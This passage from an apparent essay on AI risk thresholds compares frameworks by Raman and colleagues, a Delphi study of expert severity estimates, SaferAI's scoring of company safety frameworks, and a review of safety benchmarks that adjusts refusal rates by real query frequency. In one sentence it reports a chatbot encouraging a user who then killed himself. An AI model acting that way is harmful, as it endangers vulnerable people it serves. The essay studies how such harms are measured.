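| Toxicity | The model complies with requests for illegal toxic content, or its output has a strong link to large-scale violence or human rights violations | One illegal image counts as much as a million |
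| Discrimination | The model does worse on bias tests than industry standards allow, and outcomes differ substantially between groups | The result depends on which outcome one compares |
| Socioeconomic disruption | The model can displace many jobs without adequate support, leaving large groups with no means to live | No test before release could measure this |

Their first draft, in November 2024, defined intolerable risks only in terms of malicious uses of a model's abilities. After a workshop and changes in European policy, they concluded that the most probable insidious risks would come from the cumulative effects of AI in critical fields. They now want thresholds to cover smaller harms that can compound, as well as single catastrophes. They also propose setting the threshold at a "substantial" increase in risk, to leave some margin before the risk becomes severe.

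The toxicity threshold doesn't specify a frequency, so a model that complied with one in ten million requests for illegal images would cross it, as would a model that complied with every request. Almost any image generator might cross it eventually, so a regulator could not use it to decide which company to deal with first. The threshold is also narrower than the concern behind it. Raman and colleagues mention a user who killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him, but encouraging one suicide might not count as illegal content, large-scale violence or a human rights violation.

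Raman and colleagues give numbers for the discrimination threshold. They say there is typically little significant disparity if the ratio between two groups' outcomes is from 0.8 to 1.2, but that the test means little unless evaluators also look at people who belong to several disadvantaged groups. The result also depends on which outcome is compared. The imaginary chatbot gives unsafe advice in 1% of English conversations and 5% of conversations in another language. The ratio of the unsafe rates is 5, far outside the range, while the ratio of the safe rates is 95/99, or 0.96, well inside it. A company could therefore pass or fail with the same model, depending on which ratio it reported.

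Raman and colleagues don't rank the eight areas, and some of their examples use placeholders instead of figures, such as a rise in the reach of misinformation by "x%". But they explain how a regulator might calculate the figures. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration considers the chance that a device malfunctions, the chance that a malfunction harms the patient, and the number of patients exposed. The drug-dose calculation above follows almost the same steps.

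Raman and colleagues also hold that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk. This makes sense for an engineered pandemic but is harder to apply to bias or job losses, where a product that does some harm may also do a great deal of good. The British duty to keep a risk as low as reasonably practicable would suit such cases better. Raman and colleagues allow something similar in practice by saying that some thresholds should lead to stronger safeguards instead of an immediate halt.

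### Grading likelihood against impact

Both the UK's National Risk Register and the EU's Code of Practice combine likelihood with impact. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) tried a similar method on 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination and loss of privacy to weapons. For each risk, 272 experts divided their probability among five levels of severity for the period from late 2025 to late 2030. The experts answered in three anonymous rounds and could revise their answers after seeing other experts' reasons, a procedure called a Delphi study.

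The highest level, catastrophic, meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level if organisations and governments carried on as usual. With practical safeguards, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. The other 19 were above 5%.

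These results weaken the assumption that only a few risk areas could be severe enough for a safety framework. False information was among the five most severe risks, although OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework months earlier. The scale does not require harm to come from a single incident, so an expert could count losses that built up over many events. This may explain why familiar harms scored so high.

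The percentages are much less reliable. They are averages of personal judgements, which a few high answers can raise a lot. If one expert in ten said 50% and the rest said zero, the average would be 5%. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and note that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% line.

The ranking also has a weakness common to ordinal scales: a mean of class numbers can hide much larger differences in harm. Dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks all have a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, but their chances of catastrophe are 21.5%, 16.6% and 21.0%. A harm that is certain to reach level 3 has the same mean, 3, as one with equal chances of levels 1 and 5. Yet level 3 covers 1 to 99 casualties, while a 50% chance of level 5 implies at least 500,000 expected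 deaths. Saeri and colleagues published the underlying probabilities, so readers can roughly rank the risks by expected loss.

### What stands in the way

The December 2025 scoring of company frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives some idea of how far the industry is from such a ranking. Researchers at SaferAI, which also produced the framework by Campos and colleagues, turned that framework into 65 weighted criteria and scored the twelve companies' documents from 0% to 100% on each. Other members of the team checked the scores. Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and the median was 18%.

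Nine of the twelve companies monitored only two to four risk areas, and most did not explain their choice. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% on giving reasons for the areas they excluded. Scores on threat modelling ranged from 4% to 41%. No company published probability or severity scores that would show which of its identified risks ranked highest, though OpenAI has since included estimates of both for three categories in its May 2026 document for regulators.

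The scores have limits because SaferAI deliberately measured the companies against practice in older industries such as nuclear power, and counted what a document promises, not how well the company carries it out. It also assessed Anthropic's policy before the 2026 rewrite. A company can score low even if it covers lesser harms. Cohere, which includes discriminatory outputs, came last with 8%, so adding more harms to a framework evidently doesn't supply a method for ranking them.

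The gap may exist partly because good methods for assessing risk are scarce. A company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. Companies could copy much of the governance they lack from one another, but they would find less to copy on assessing risk.

Developers also have a legal reason to keep their frameworks short. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, so each added promise is another the state could enforce. A stated tolerance for deaths from bad advice could become evidence in a lawsuit, even if it were stricter than current practice. If a regulator set the figure, that would remove part of the problem, and both Koessler and colleagues and Campos and colleagues think regulators should set it.

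The tests that companies run are another obstacle. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. In 166 of them, the main or only result was a proportion of passes and failures, so a model that makes a rude remark can have the same score as one that encourages a suicide. The review found 36 benchmarks that distinguished between levels of severity, but only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels, such as an industry standard. The other 22 relied on the developers' judgement or a language model's labels, or gave no explanation.

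Frequency is missing too, because a benchmark shows how often a model fails on test questions, not how often people ask such questions. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

Calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in that category

They applied it to Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model, with refusal rates from a safety benchmark and shares from a collection of real chatbot conversations. Multiplying their printed figures gives these results:

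| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Answered requests per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

Yu and colleagues instead report about 11,500 per million for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, the figures you get by swapping the two shares. If the printed shares are wrong, their results are right and violence is the most frequent category. Either way, the refusal rates are all above 80%, while the frequencies differ by a factor of several hundred or more.

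In the table, the model answers sexual requests about 820 times as often as requests about self-harm. For self-harm to rank higher by expected loss, the average self-harm answer would have to do more than 820 times as much damage as the average sexual one. That is quite possible, since much sexual content harms nobody and one answer about self-harm could contribute to a death, but the benchmark has no severity figures to check this against.

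The formula also assumes that answering is harmful and refusing is safe. A sympathetic answer to someone in distress may be better than a refusal, which can send a person to a worse source. Wrong drug doses need a different first term, because the user has asked a legitimate question and the harm comes from the model's mistake. A company could use the model's error rate as the first term and multiply it by the share of queries about doses.

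Companies that run their own chatbots are well placed to rank lesser harms because they can measure what people ask. OpenAI's October 2025 figures allow a rough estimate for one hazard. About 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and the newer GPT-5 fell short of OpenAI's standards in 9% of the company's difficult test conversations on suicide and self-harm. Multiplying the two gives 45 poor answers per million messages. The true rate is probably much lower, because ordinary conversations are easier than the test ones. To rank this hazard against others, OpenAI would still need to know how often a poor answer changes what the person does next.
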